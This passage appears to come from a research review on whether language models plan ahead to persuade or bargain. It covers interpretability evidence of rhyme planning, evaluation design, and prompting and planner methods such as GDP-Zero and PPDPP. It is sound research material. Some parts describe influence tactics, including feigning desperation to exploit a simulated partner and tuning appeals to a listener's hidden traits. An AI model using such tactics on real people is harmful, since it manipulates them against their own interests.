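One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations to predict a property of text the model hasn't written yet. In 2025 Dong and colleagues used probes on models that had read a request for a story, and treated successful predictions about the coming reply as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, think successful prediction isn't enough to show planning. The output of a program that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is perfectly predictable even though the program plans nothing, and a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

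A stricter proposed definition of planning has two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word. Backward planning more closely resembles a fundraiser asking a question to prepare for an appeal.

Rhyme is a convenient test of planning because it tightly constrains the last word of a line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts two ways to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model could improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it could choose the rhyme in advance and write towards it.

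In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. They decomposed the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to represent one concept. In one rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model sometimes improvises or because their method missed some plans.

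*Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for similar signs in the openly available Qwen, Gemma and Llama model families. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. A probe at the line break predicted that word far better than a probe on ordinary text predicted the word eight tokens ahead, so general predictability does not explain the result. The signal at the line break emerged only as models got larger.

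Hanna and Ameisen's results for Qwen-3 are mixed. They tested five instruction-tuned models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. The model therefore chose the article based on a word it had not yet written, though that word was only one step away.

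Planning was weaker on couplets. The researchers suppressed the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened a different one. The larger models then ended the second line on the new sound about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did little to make it more likely. With the new sound still strengthened, a model was about as likely to reach the new rhyme from its original wording as from the wording it produced under the intervention. *What's the plan?* (2026), which also requires both forward and backward planning, reports more positive results, with evidence of planning in rhymes and question answering across 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters.

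Hanna and Ameisen suspect that a model learns to plan one kind of task at a time, starting with those that are common and affect its prediction error most. That would explain why a model can prepare for the word "accountant" but not for a rhyme. It also gives a reason to doubt that pretraining would teach unusual conversational strategies early. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from text it prepared badly.

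Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen-3 models in these experiments were all trained further after pretraining, so it's uncertain whether their planning came from pretraining. Qwen, Gemma and Llama models come in both pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions, and the family name alone doesn't identify the version.

The plans also ran within a single reply, and their targets were words that the model itself would write. A fundraiser's plan has to allow for a reply that someone else writes. A transformer could in principle form a plan before the other person's reply and use it afterwards, much as Claude used the planned rhyme, because activations from earlier tokens remain available later in the conversation. But the couplet evidence doesn't show whether a model would do this.

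### Training a model to predict the next turn

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, tested prediction across turns more directly by training a model to produce the next turn in everyday conversations written by people. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, because it followed their formatting instructions more consistently than a pretrained-only model.

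They compared two training targets. One was the probability the model assigned to the person's actual reply. The other was a score from a judge, another copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which rated how closely a generated reply matched the real one in meaning and how much of the real reply's information it included. For each target, they trained one version that answered immediately and one that first wrote private reasoning.

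Without reasoning, training on probability is ordinary imitation fine-tuning. With reasoning, the researchers used reinforcement learning to favour thoughts *z* that made the real reply *y* more probable after a conversation *x*. They maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

which is never greater than the log-probability of the real reply averaged over all possible thoughts, so raising it pushes up a guaranteed minimum.

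The researchers then measured the log-probability that each model assigned to real replies in new conversations, where values closer to zero are better. They also had two people choose between the model's reply and the real one in 100 conversations per model, without knowing which was which. If a model's replies were as good as the real ones, they would be chosen about half the time.

| Training | Mean log-probability of real replies | Wins against real replies |
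|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Imitation | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge-trained models' scores kept rising while their predictions of what people would say got worse. They wrote long, over-accommodating replies, repeated earlier details and sometimes put several possible answers in brackets. Reasoning made this worse. When the training target was the probability of the real reply, reasoning improved prediction, although the 2.5-point difference in human preference is too small to mean much with 100 conversations.

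In one example, a mother talks to a sick child. The imitation-trained model generates a reply suggesting that the child should perhaps go to the doctor. The model trained to reason about the real reply generates a promise to call the doctor and stay at home with the child, which fits what a mother would want. This is the kind of inference we would expect from Andreas's argument, but it is only one example, and the researchers selected it.

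The judge's failure is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The most successful method in the experiment was also a form of reinforcement learning, and the same tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5. Also, neither target rewarded an outcome. The judge compared each reply with a human's, and nobody measured whether a reply changed what the other person later believed or did.

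Gandhi and colleagues show that training on real turns can make a model much better at anticipating what people will say. For strategic influence, such a model may be most useful for predicting the listener's replies, which a planner has to estimate before it can compare openings. But a model could predict a stranger's answer to the question about children very accurately and still open with the direct request, because that is how most fundraisers begin.

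## How to test whether a model influences strategically

To find out whether a model uses its predictions of people's replies to choose what to say, a researcher has to decide in advance which models to compare, what will count as success, what will count as a sign of planning, and who the models will talk to.

### Which models to compare

The cleanest comparison uses four checkpoints of one model, which are copies of its weights saved at different stages of training, so that size, design and pretraining text stay the same. The first is pretrained only, and it alone gives direct evidence of what pretraining teaches. The second is instruction-tuned. The other two start from the instruction-tuned checkpoint, one fine-tuned to imitate example conversations and the other trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning on outcomes.

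Recent negotiation studies usually don't test the pretrained model from before instruction tuning, even when they call a model "base". *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) measures how much reinforcement learning improved four Gemma 4 sellers over their "base" models, which were instruction-tuned. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares its trained buyer with an "untrained base model" that is actually the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) also starts from Qwen3 models labelled "base". The larger one had probably been instruction-tuned too, because as the seller it closed 97% of the feasible deals with GPT-4.1 through a protocol of software commands.

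In these papers, "base" means the assistant model before the researchers' own training, so a gain over it shows what negotiation training adds to an assistant. A pretrained-only model might do worse than the assistant because it follows instructions poorly, or better because nobody has trained it to be agreeable.

Direct evidence on that seems scarce. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) come closest in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, which they describe as the first systematic comparison of its kind. They took 120 pairs of models, each a pretrained-only checkpoint and its further-trained counterpart, and tested how well they predicted 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In the persuasion game, for example, a seller recommends products over 20 rounds and profits from every sale, whether or not the product is good, while a person decides each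 time whether to buy. They gave each model the game so far, read off the probabilities it assigned to the possible decisions, and correlated them with what the person did.

The pretrained-only model predicted real players' behaviour better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, including 75 of 79 in bargaining and 32 of 36 in persuasion. In the first round, however, the further-trained models did better, by 61 to 32 in bargaining. From the second round on, they did worse, by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues think that later training makes a model favour behaviour that people approve of, whereas real players bluff and retaliate once they have a history with each other.

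These results support the view that pretraining teaches models a lot about how people react over several turns, and suggest that training a model as an assistant can obscure some of that knowledge. But the models in this study never made any moves themselves, so the results don't show whether a model with only pretraining would bargain or persuade well.

Even a pretrained-only checkpoint has some assistant behaviour, because web text collected since late 2022 includes chatbot conversations that people posted online, and some developers add question-and-answer data near the end of pretraining. If such a model asks a stranger good questions, it may have learned to do so from the output of assistants trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers can check this only if the developer publishes the training text.

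It is also hard to give every checkpoint the same prompt, because an instruction-tuned model is tuned to answer requests in a chat format, while a pretrained-only model needs a text to continue. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with an unfinished data field, and the pretrained-only models put about 90% of their probability on the words for the possible decisions. With looser endings the figure fell below 10%, which would have made the models look incompetent. To check whether the format explained the result, the researchers also compared the models in each pair using the plain prompt for both, then the chat format for both. The pretrained-only models still won about five comparisons for every one they lost in each format.

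For a live conversation, a pretrained-only model could receive a transcript with labelled speakers, and software could stop it when it starts writing the partner's lines. Every checkpoint should get the same facts and the same description of a skilled speaker. Without that description, a model that imitates whoever the context suggests will imitate an average speaker. Every checkpoint should also have the same sampling settings and the same number of attempts, because picking the best of many tries is a separate test of what a model can do.

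Tabacof and Joglekar's design is a good template. Their trained and untrained sellers used identical sampling settings and faced the same buyers with the same private preferences. Each seller played 1,152 negotiations, but with only 64 random seeds, each reused across nine kinds of sale and two buyers. The researchers therefore calculated their margins of error as if they had 64 independent observations. Those margins don't account for variation between training runs, because they trained each version only once.

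They acknowledge that their study lacks a scripted seller. Comparing a model with a seller that names a fixed offer and waits would show how much of the model's score requires no skill. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does include a baseline of this kind, using three simple programs that concede at a fixed rate.

### What to count as success

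Chawla and colleagues recommend measuring the quality of the language, the influence on the partner, and the partner's opinion of the speaker. Influence on the partner matters most when testing for strategic influence, since a fluent and likeable fundraiser may raise no money. The partner's opinion is still worth recording, because a buyer who gets a low price but leaves the seller furious may have done badly if the two ever deal again.

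The amount of money people give is the most direct measure of influence, because it records an action that cost them something. Attitude change is easier to measure. People rate their agreement with a claim before and after the conversation, and the researcher compares the shift with that of a control group who talked about something unrelated, since ratings can change without any persuasion. But a change in ratings may fade or never affect what people do.

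Bargaining allows a more exact measure if the researcher assigns each side a private limit. Suppose a buyer can pay up to $100 and a seller can go down to $60. The surplus is the $40 between the limits. At a price of $70 the buyer gets $30 of it, or 75%. In general, for a buyer's limit *b*, a seller's limit *s* and a price *p*,

$$\text{buyer's share} = \frac{b - p}{b - s}$$

Many evaluations report how often a model reaches a deal, which is easy to count but can be badly misleading. Bergemann and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The table shows its results in negotiations where a deal was possible. Its opponent was o3-mini, an OpenAI model it had not negotiated with in training. The last column is the product of the other two and counts a failed negotiation as zero.

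| Role and training | Deals reached | Share of surplus per deal | Share per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, after imitation | 64% | 37% | 24% |
| Buyer, after reinforcement learning | 94% | 13% | 12% |
| Seller, after imitation | 41% | 61% | 25% |
| Seller, after reinforcement learning | 96% | 38% | 36% |

Reinforcement learning raised the buyer's deal rate by 29 points and halved what it obtained. The seller also got less from each deal, but made enough extra deals to gain more overall. Neither the deal rate nor the share per deal is enough by itself, because reporting only one could make either training method look better.

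Counting a failed negotiation as zero is also a choice. Tabacof and Joglekar score it as −0.3, on a scale where the worst possible contract is 0 and the best is 1. With a penalty of 0.3 of the surplus for each failure, the imitation-trained version of Bergemann and colleagues' buyer would still be ahead, but only by about 13% to 10%. With a penalty above roughly 0.39, it would fall behind. The researcher should therefore set the penalty before the test, based on what ending without a deal would mean for the person the model represents.

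Some test negotiations should set the seller's minimum price above the buyer's maximum, so that any agreement is a mistake by at least one side. Half of Bergemann and colleagues' test cases do this, which exposes a model that reaches deals merely by giving in.

### Signs of planning

A high score doesn't show how the model got it. Suppose half of the strangers in the charity example are parents, and asking about children has no effect by itself. An appeal about raising children works on 70% of parents but only 10% of other people, while a general request works on 30% of both. These numbers are also invented, and they give the two openings the same success rates as before, 30% and 50%.

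| Fundraiser | Parents | Others | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the general request | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Makes the appeal about children | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Asks, then always makes the appeal about children | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Asks, then chooses the request to fit the answer | 70% | 30% | 50% |

An obvious test is to compare the whole conversation with a single message. The adaptive fundraiser does 20 points better than the general request but only 10 points better than the best single message, so using the general request as the comparison doubles the apparent value of conversation. To find the best message, a researcher can try many on one group of people and then measure the most successful one on a new group. Measuring it on the same group would overstate its success, because the top result among many is partly due to luck.

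If a model outperforms the best single message, the conversation helped, but a longer exchange may help simply by holding the person's attention. The fundraiser in the third row of the table controls for this by asking the same question and ignoring the answer. Any advantage over it must come from adapting to the answer.

To test adaptation more closely, Zhang and colleagues built artificial bargaining partners that follow known rules and have traits hidden from the model: a price limit, a degree of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. In some versions the partner's wording reveals its stance, and in others it reveals little. A model that uses such cues should do better when the wording reveals more.

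The same negotiation can then run under three conditions. In the ordinary one, the model has to infer the traits. In another, it receives the exact probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to them, given the conversation so far. In the last, it learns the traits outright. If *U* is the average value obtained and the star marks the best strategy that the researchers can calculate, the shortfall splits into three parts:

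$$U^{*} - U_{\text{ordinary}} = (U_{\text{probabilities}} - U_{\text{ordinary}}) + (U_{\text{told}} - U_{\text{probabilities}}) + (U^{*} - U_{\text{told}})$$

The first bracket measures how much the model loses by drawing poor inferences. The second measures the value of information that nobody could yet infer from the conversation, including anything the model could have asked about but didn't. The third measures how much the model loses by misusing facts it has. In the charity example, suppose a model makes the appeal about children to everyone. If it stays at 40% after learning who is a parent, it is failing to use that information. If it rises to 50%, it could use the information but hadn't obtained it. The calculated best strategy is best only against these artificial partners, so it doesn't show how well anyone could do against people.

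Adapting to an answer doesn't show that the model planned, because it may have asked the question out of habit. Asking uses up a turn, so the researcher can test for this by removing the reason to ask. If the fundraiser can send only one message, it can't use the answer, and a planner should switch to the appeal about children. A planner should also skip the question if the stranger's profile already mentions two daughters. A model that keeps asking in both cases is following a habit.

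The same caution applies to bold opening offers, which risk the deal for a better price. After one version of reinforcement learning, Tabacof and Joglekar's largest seller opened with specific terms in nearly every negotiation. This could be a fixed routine that happens to work. They point out that testing whether the opening caused the gain would require another experiment, in which sellers must use a set opening.

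Another test is to remove or shuffle the early turns and see whether the model succeeds less often. With a simulated partner, a researcher can edit the conversation before the final request and let it continue, but with people the change has to happen live, for instance by replacing the model's questions with small talk for a random half of participants. If success doesn't fall, the early turns contributed nothing. If it does, the cause may be that a shuffled conversation makes no sense, so it is better to substitute turns that are equally coherent but less informative. Even then, a drop shows only that the early turns were useful, not that the model planned them, because a script written by a good fundraiser would also do worse without its early turns. Researchers therefore also need to run the test that changes how useful a question is.

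### Who should be on the other side

Testing a claim that a model influences people eventually requires human partners. A study needs about 385 people for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing four checkpoints would take more than 1,500 people.

*GLEE* (2024), which supplied most of the decisions in Shapira and colleagues' comparison, shows how such a study can work. People bargained with language models through a website that gave the other player an ordinary name, and the researchers did not say that it was a model. Researchers should tell all participants the same thing about the other player, because Shi and colleagues found that donations depended on whether people thought the chatbot was human. Each checkpoint should also play both sides, because in *GLEE*'s bargaining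 games people clearly outperformed the models of the time in one role and did considerably worse than them in the other.

Most studies use simulated partners because people are expensive, but simulated partners are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares real and simulated customers of a service agent. About 29% of the real customers' messages were short, against 1% of GPT-4o's. The simulated customers were uniformly polite, volunteered all relevant information at the start, and cooperated even when the agent made mistakes. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real customers and up to 77.8% of simulated ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several other studies in which instruction-tuned models playing users were similarly predictable and cooperative.

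Shapira and colleagues' results suggest a related problem in bargaining, although a simulated buyer with a private limit has more reason to resist than a simulated customer. Simulated partners are usually instruction-tuned models, and these predicted people's decisions worst from the second round on, when an early move would have its effect. A pretrained-only model might be a more realistic partner, and so might a model trained on real people's replies, like Gandhi and colleagues'.

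These faults can exaggerate or hide the ability of the model under test. An agreeable donor makes every fundraiser look more persuasive. But a donor who mentions two children unprompted removes the advantage of asking, so a model that can't plan will score as well as one that can. To limit the effect of volunteered facts, a researcher can instruct the partner to reveal a fact only in reply to a relevant question, then check the transcripts to see whether it did so.

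Simulated partners can also have weaknesses that a model learns to exploit. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, found that pretending to be desperate raised a model's payoff against GPT-4 by 20%. The trick might also work on people, but we can't learn that from a test against GPT-4. A simulated seller may also agree to a price below its own cost. Liu and colleagues used software to block such offers during training so that their buyer could not profit from them.

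The test should include partners from model families not used in training. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their sellers against two GPT models and tested them against a newer GPT model and Claude Sonnet 5. One small seller, trained with an unusually high learning rate, improved on average, but its gain came mostly from the GPT buyer. With only one buyer from each family, the researchers couldn't tell whether the seller had adapted to GPT models in general or had found a weakness in that one. Testing against two or more buyers from each family would help distinguish these explanations.

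## What prompting and added planners achieve without retraining the model

An added planner is useful only if the model does better with it than without it, so this section starts with models given only a goal and some instructions. Almost all the models that researchers have tested this way are instruction-tuned, so the results are only indirect evidence of what the models learned in pretraining.

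### Bargaining with only a goal

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on TERMS-Bench, their benchmark in which models negotiate with artificial partners that have hidden traits. Each model was given a price limit, the rules and the role of buyer or seller, and played the same 1,800 negotiations at its highest reasoning setting. When a deal was possible, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini reached one more than 93% of the time, but the terms varied a lot.

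| Bargainer | Deals reached | Share of surplus per negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% |

The program in the table only follows a fixed rule, giving up 30% of the distance left to its limit with each offer. Recent models clearly beat it, but GPT-4o-mini did not. The best model got only about 77% of what the calculated best strategy obtains. Newer versions aren't always better, since Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Opus 4.6.

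Surprisingly, every model got a smaller share, by 1 to 6 percentage points, when the partner's wording revealed its stance than when the wording revealed little. Zhang and colleagues think the models concede too much to friendly partners and cope badly with pushy ones. The models' stated guesses about the partner's limit, urgency and stance also got no more accurate over ten rounds.

Giving Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to its partner's traits closed only 1% of the gap to the best strategy. Telling it the traits outright more than closed the gap. So Opus 4.7 can use facts about its partner, but bargains poorly when those facts are uncertain. GPT-4o-mini barely improved even when told the traits.

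TERMS-Bench tests pricing better than persuasion, because the formulas behind the partner's decisions use the model's offers and not its words. Two language models bargaining with each other can respond to each other's words, but they also agree easily and lose value. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for theoretical rational bargainers. After the cost of delay, the models kept 66% of the possible surplus and the rational bargainers kept 96%.

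### Persuading a listener whose mind is hidden

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which the persuader, like the fundraiser in the charity example, needs information that only the listener can supply. The persuader wants the listener to pick one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development, that the listener may like, dislike or not care about. There are nine facts about these effects, and the listener is missing four. Revealing two particular facts would win the listener over, but revealing all of them leads the listener to a proposal the persuader doesn't want. Praising only the persuader's own proposal doesn't work either.

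The persuader tries to convince a listener, which is a program that answers questions truthfully, volunteers nothing and responds only to facts. The persuader sees what the listener knows and values in the "revealed" condition but has to ask in the "hidden" condition. OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded 78% of the time in the revealed condition, compared with 22% for people. In the hidden condition, people succeeded 29% of the time, while o1-preview did significantly worse and not clearly better than chance.

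In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a later reasoning model, o3, and then replaced the program with human listeners. In one version the listeners acted on values the researchers assigned, and in another they acted on their own values.

| Listener | Hidden: o3 | Hidden: people | Revealed: o3 | Revealed: people |
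|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

With the program, o3 did ask questions, averaging 4.7 per game compared with 6.1 for human persuaders. But it then disclosed 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for people, and a persuader who discloses that many is likely to include a reason to choose something else. A persuader who disclosed six facts at random would win about 7.5% of games, so o3 did no better than guessing.

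o3 also asked human listeners with assigned values almost nothing (0.4 questions per game), yet it still won half the hidden games. Moore and colleagues calculated that it would have won only 2% of these games if the program had been the listener in the same conversations. People were easier to persuade. They may have volunteered what they wanted, and when two proposals looked equally good, they could choose the persuader's, whereas the program stuck to its first choice.

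So a high success rate with people isn't evidence that the model worked out what they knew. The human experiments are also small. The researchers excluded about 60% of the games, mostly because listeners' first choices didn't fit their values, and the 94% is based on 18 games.

o3 dates from April 2025, and a newer model may do better. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan a series of actions that would lead other agents to hold particular beliefs, without persuading them in conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants did. That counts against any general inability to plan around another mind. It doesn't tell us whether GPT-5 would ask a listener the right questions and then hold back the wrong facts.

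### Prompts that ask for a strategy first

If a model has a skill but doesn't use it, the easiest remedy is to prompt it to choose an approach before replying. ProCoT, a method from 2023, has the model write a short analysis of the conversation, pick a strategy for the next turn, and then reply.

*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared ProCoT with a plain prompt on three tasks. ChatGPT played both sides and judged the results. In the bargaining task, the tested model was the buyer. A deal scored from 0 at the seller's target price to 1 at the buyer's, and no deal scored 0. ProCoT raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 38% to 53%, and the average score from 0.16 to 0.25. The average score per deal (the overall average divided by the deal rate) rose only from 0.41 to 0.47, so most of the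 gain came from closing more deals.

ProCoT did little good on the other tasks. The success rate rose from 77% to 79% in emotional support and fell from 69% to 55% in tutoring. ChatGPT was already a decent tutor, and having to choose from five teaching strategies evidently made it worse.

Strategic prompts also help in *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a benchmark whose simulated listeners are hard to convince. The persuader, always a DeepSeek model, succeeded 5 to 24 percentage points more often with a strategic method than with a direct one. But such scores depend at least as much on the listener as on the persuader. With the strategic method, the success rate was 10% when one model played the listener and 49% when another did, and it ranged from 81% to 100% on three other benchmarks.

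*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) scores negotiators on how well their behaviour fits human bargaining preferences. Several models closed more deals when their prompts included feedback based on this score, although a model can also close more deals by giving in.

### Searching through imagined conversations

A strategy prompt makes the model plan its next move, but not necessarily anything beyond it. In *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, Yu, Chen and Yu (2023) had ChatGPT simulate how the conversation might continue before each reply. Their system, GDP-Zero, requires no training and uses the kind of tree search found in the strongest Go programs. ChatGPT simulates both the fundraiser and the donor, and also acts as the judge.

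The search works with types of move, such as an emotional appeal or a request for a donation. For each move *a* that could come next, it records the number of imagined conversations that began with that move, *N*(*a*), and their average value, *Q*(*a*). It then explores the move with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where the sum counts all the imagined conversations so far and *c* sets how much the search favours moves it has seldom tried. (The usual version of this rule also multiplies the second term by the probability that the model itself would make the move.)

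Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search has imagined nine conversations from the start of the charity appeal and that *c* is 0.2.

| Opening move | Times tried | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a donation | 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.6/6 = 0.40 |
| Ask about children | 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.6/3 = 0.55 |
| Give facts about the charity | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.6/3 = 0.40 |

The search picks the question about children. ChatGPT writes it, then answers as a donor with two children. The same rule picks the next move, such as an appeal to parents, and ChatGPT writes the appeal and the donor's reaction. The search has now reached a point it has not explored, so it samples ChatGPT several times for possible next moves and adds them to the tree.

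To judge the position, GDP-Zero adds the line "Would you like to make a donation?" and has ChatGPT answer repeatedly as the donor. If 8 answers out of 10 are favourable, the value is 0.8. The question about children has now had three tries, and its average becomes

$$0.35 + \frac{0.8 - 0.35}{3} = 0.50$$

The search credits both the appeal to parents and the question. The credit for the question matters more, because it shows that the search can assign value to a move that persuades nobody by itself but leads to a good outcome.

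If the search stopped here, GDP-Zero would still ask for a donation, because its final choice is the move it has tried most often, not the one with the best average result. But the question now scores about 0.66, against 0.41 for each of the other moves, so it will soon overtake them in tries unless its later results are bad. A search with too few rehearsals may stop before then.

The simulated donor may differ from one rehearsal to the next, for example by having no children. GDP-Zero therefore stores the sequence of moves in the tree instead of the exact words. It keeps a few versions of each exchange and averages over them, so a single lucky reply from the simulated donor can't determine which move it chooses.

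With 50 rehearsals, ChatGPT as judge preferred the planned reply to its ordinary one in 59% of comparisons. With five or ten rehearsals under the same settings, the figure was about 51%, which is no real preference. The extra rehearsals raised the run time from 18 seconds to more than 12 minutes.

Online workers also talked to the chatbots, 40 to GDP-Zero and 35 to plain ChatGPT. They rated GDP-Zero more convincing (4.38 out of 5 against 4.10) and less manipulative (2.29 against 2.96). Their ratings of how likely they were to donate averaged 0.79 for GDP-Zero and 0.73 for ChatGPT, but the groups were too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

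These results are modest, but they are informative because search adds no data about how real donors react. The researchers supplied the list of moves, some example dialogues and the scoring question, and ChatGPT supplied the rest. If the planned replies really are better, ChatGPT must predict people's reactions well enough to help choose a reply, and its ordinary replies must not make full use of those predictions.

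Yu and colleagues report that the search also improved the replies of Codex, an OpenAI model that was trained to predict text and code but did not have the preference training used for ChatGPT. This is about as close as this line of work comes to testing a model that has only been pretrained.

### Planners trained beside an unchanged model

Meta built Cicero in 2022 to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. A separate planning component worked out what Cicero should do, and a language model wrote messages to fit. Cicero's success is therefore weak evidence about what its language model could have planned alone. More recent systems also separate planning from writing, but they attach the planner to a general-purpose assistant, whose weights stay fixed.

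Deng and colleagues' planner, PPDPP, is a small network that reads the conversation and picks a strategy from a fixed set, which has 11 options for bargaining. ChatGPT then receives a ready-made instruction to carry out that strategy. The planner can first learn to imitate the strategies people used in recorded dialogues, and it then improves through reinforcement learning on conversations between two copies of ChatGPT, with a third copy supplying the reward. The scores per deal in the table can be calculated from the other two bargaining columns.

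| Buyer, supporter or tutor | Deals | Price score per negotiation | Price score per deal | Emotional support | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with a plain prompt | 38% | 0.16 | 0.41 | 77% | 69% |
| With planner, imitation only | 66% | 0.23 | 0.34 | 73% | 80% |
| With planner, reinforcement learning only | 62% | 0.34 | 0.54 | 84% | 82% |
| With planner, both | 61% | 0.34 | 0.55 | 85% | 84% |

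The planner that imitated people closed many more deals than plain ChatGPT, but at worse prices. Reinforcement learning produced much better prices, and it worked almost as well without the imitation stage. Three annotators who compared PPDPP's bargaining replies with ProCoT's preferred PPDPP's only slightly more often, in 27% of cases versus 21%.

*DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) has the unchanged model narrow the choice to four moves at each turn, and a small network then picks the one with the highest estimated long-run value. The network learns those values from simulated conversations that a language model scores, and it also uses another model's running guesses about the user's emotions. On the same three tasks, success rates exceeded 94%, with an average of fewer than three turns.

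With Qwen 2.5 14B as the unchanged model, DialogXpert's buyer reached a deal more than 97% of the time and scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.34 for PPDPP. The improvement comes entirely from reaching more deals, because DialogXpert's average score per deal was about 0.45, lower than PPDPP's 0.55. The comparison also involves different language models. Rakib and colleagues list PPDPP under Vicuna 13B, but its scores are identical to those that Deng and colleagues obtained with ChatGPT.

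Their figures for DPDP, a 2024 planner that combines a fast trained network with a slow tree search, show an even sharper trade-off. Relying on the search raised the deal rate from 74% to 97% but cut the average score from 0.41 to 0.27, so a planner that looks further ahead still needs a sensible definition of success.

A planner can steer a model with signals that have no meaning in words, instead of choosing among named strategies. In *Dialogue Action Tokens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to steer Llama-2-7B-chat this way. The network reads the model's internal summary of the conversation and outputs 64 numbers. A fixed matrix turns these into two artificial tokens, which go in front of the conversation and influence the next reply. Training a whole language model with rewards for results can ruin its language, and this design avoids that problem by leaving the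 model's weights unchanged.

The network first learned to reproduce the model's normal behaviour, then learned from 10,000 three-round conversations in which the researchers had randomly varied the 64 numbers. GPT-3.5 scored these conversations on qualities such as achieving the speaker's goal, keeping secrets and maintaining the relationship. With GPT-4 as the final judge and an unsteered Llama-2 as the partner, steering raised the overall score from 3.24 to 3.59, while GPT-4 in the same role scored 3.53. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.14, at only 68% confidence, so the gain from steering is probably real, but the lead over GPT-4 could easily be noise.

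The planner in Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), *Planning without Search*, is a critic that estimates how likely a plan is to lead to a described outcome. It makes no choices itself. To train it, the researchers collected conversations by a prompted language model, including bad ones, and paired each situation and plan with a later event in the same conversation. A small network learned the likelihoods by offline reinforcement learning.

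In use, the main model proposes a plan and generates some good and bad outcomes. The critic estimates the probability of each, and the model revises its plan. In one example, the critic gives an appeal to the charity's credibility a 40% chance of reassuring the donor and a 30% chance of arousing distrust because it is too vague. Hong and colleagues report better results on persuasion and other tasks than both multi-turn reinforcement learning and prompted search, with less computation. If a model improves its plan after receiving these estimates, it could already produce a better plan but had mispredicted how the first one would turn out.

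### Missing knowledge or a poor choice

These planners don't change the model's weights, so when one improves the results, the model's own choice of moves must have left room for improvement. ChatGPT could already follow an instruction to use any of PPDPP's 11 strategies, but it lacked a good rule for picking one.

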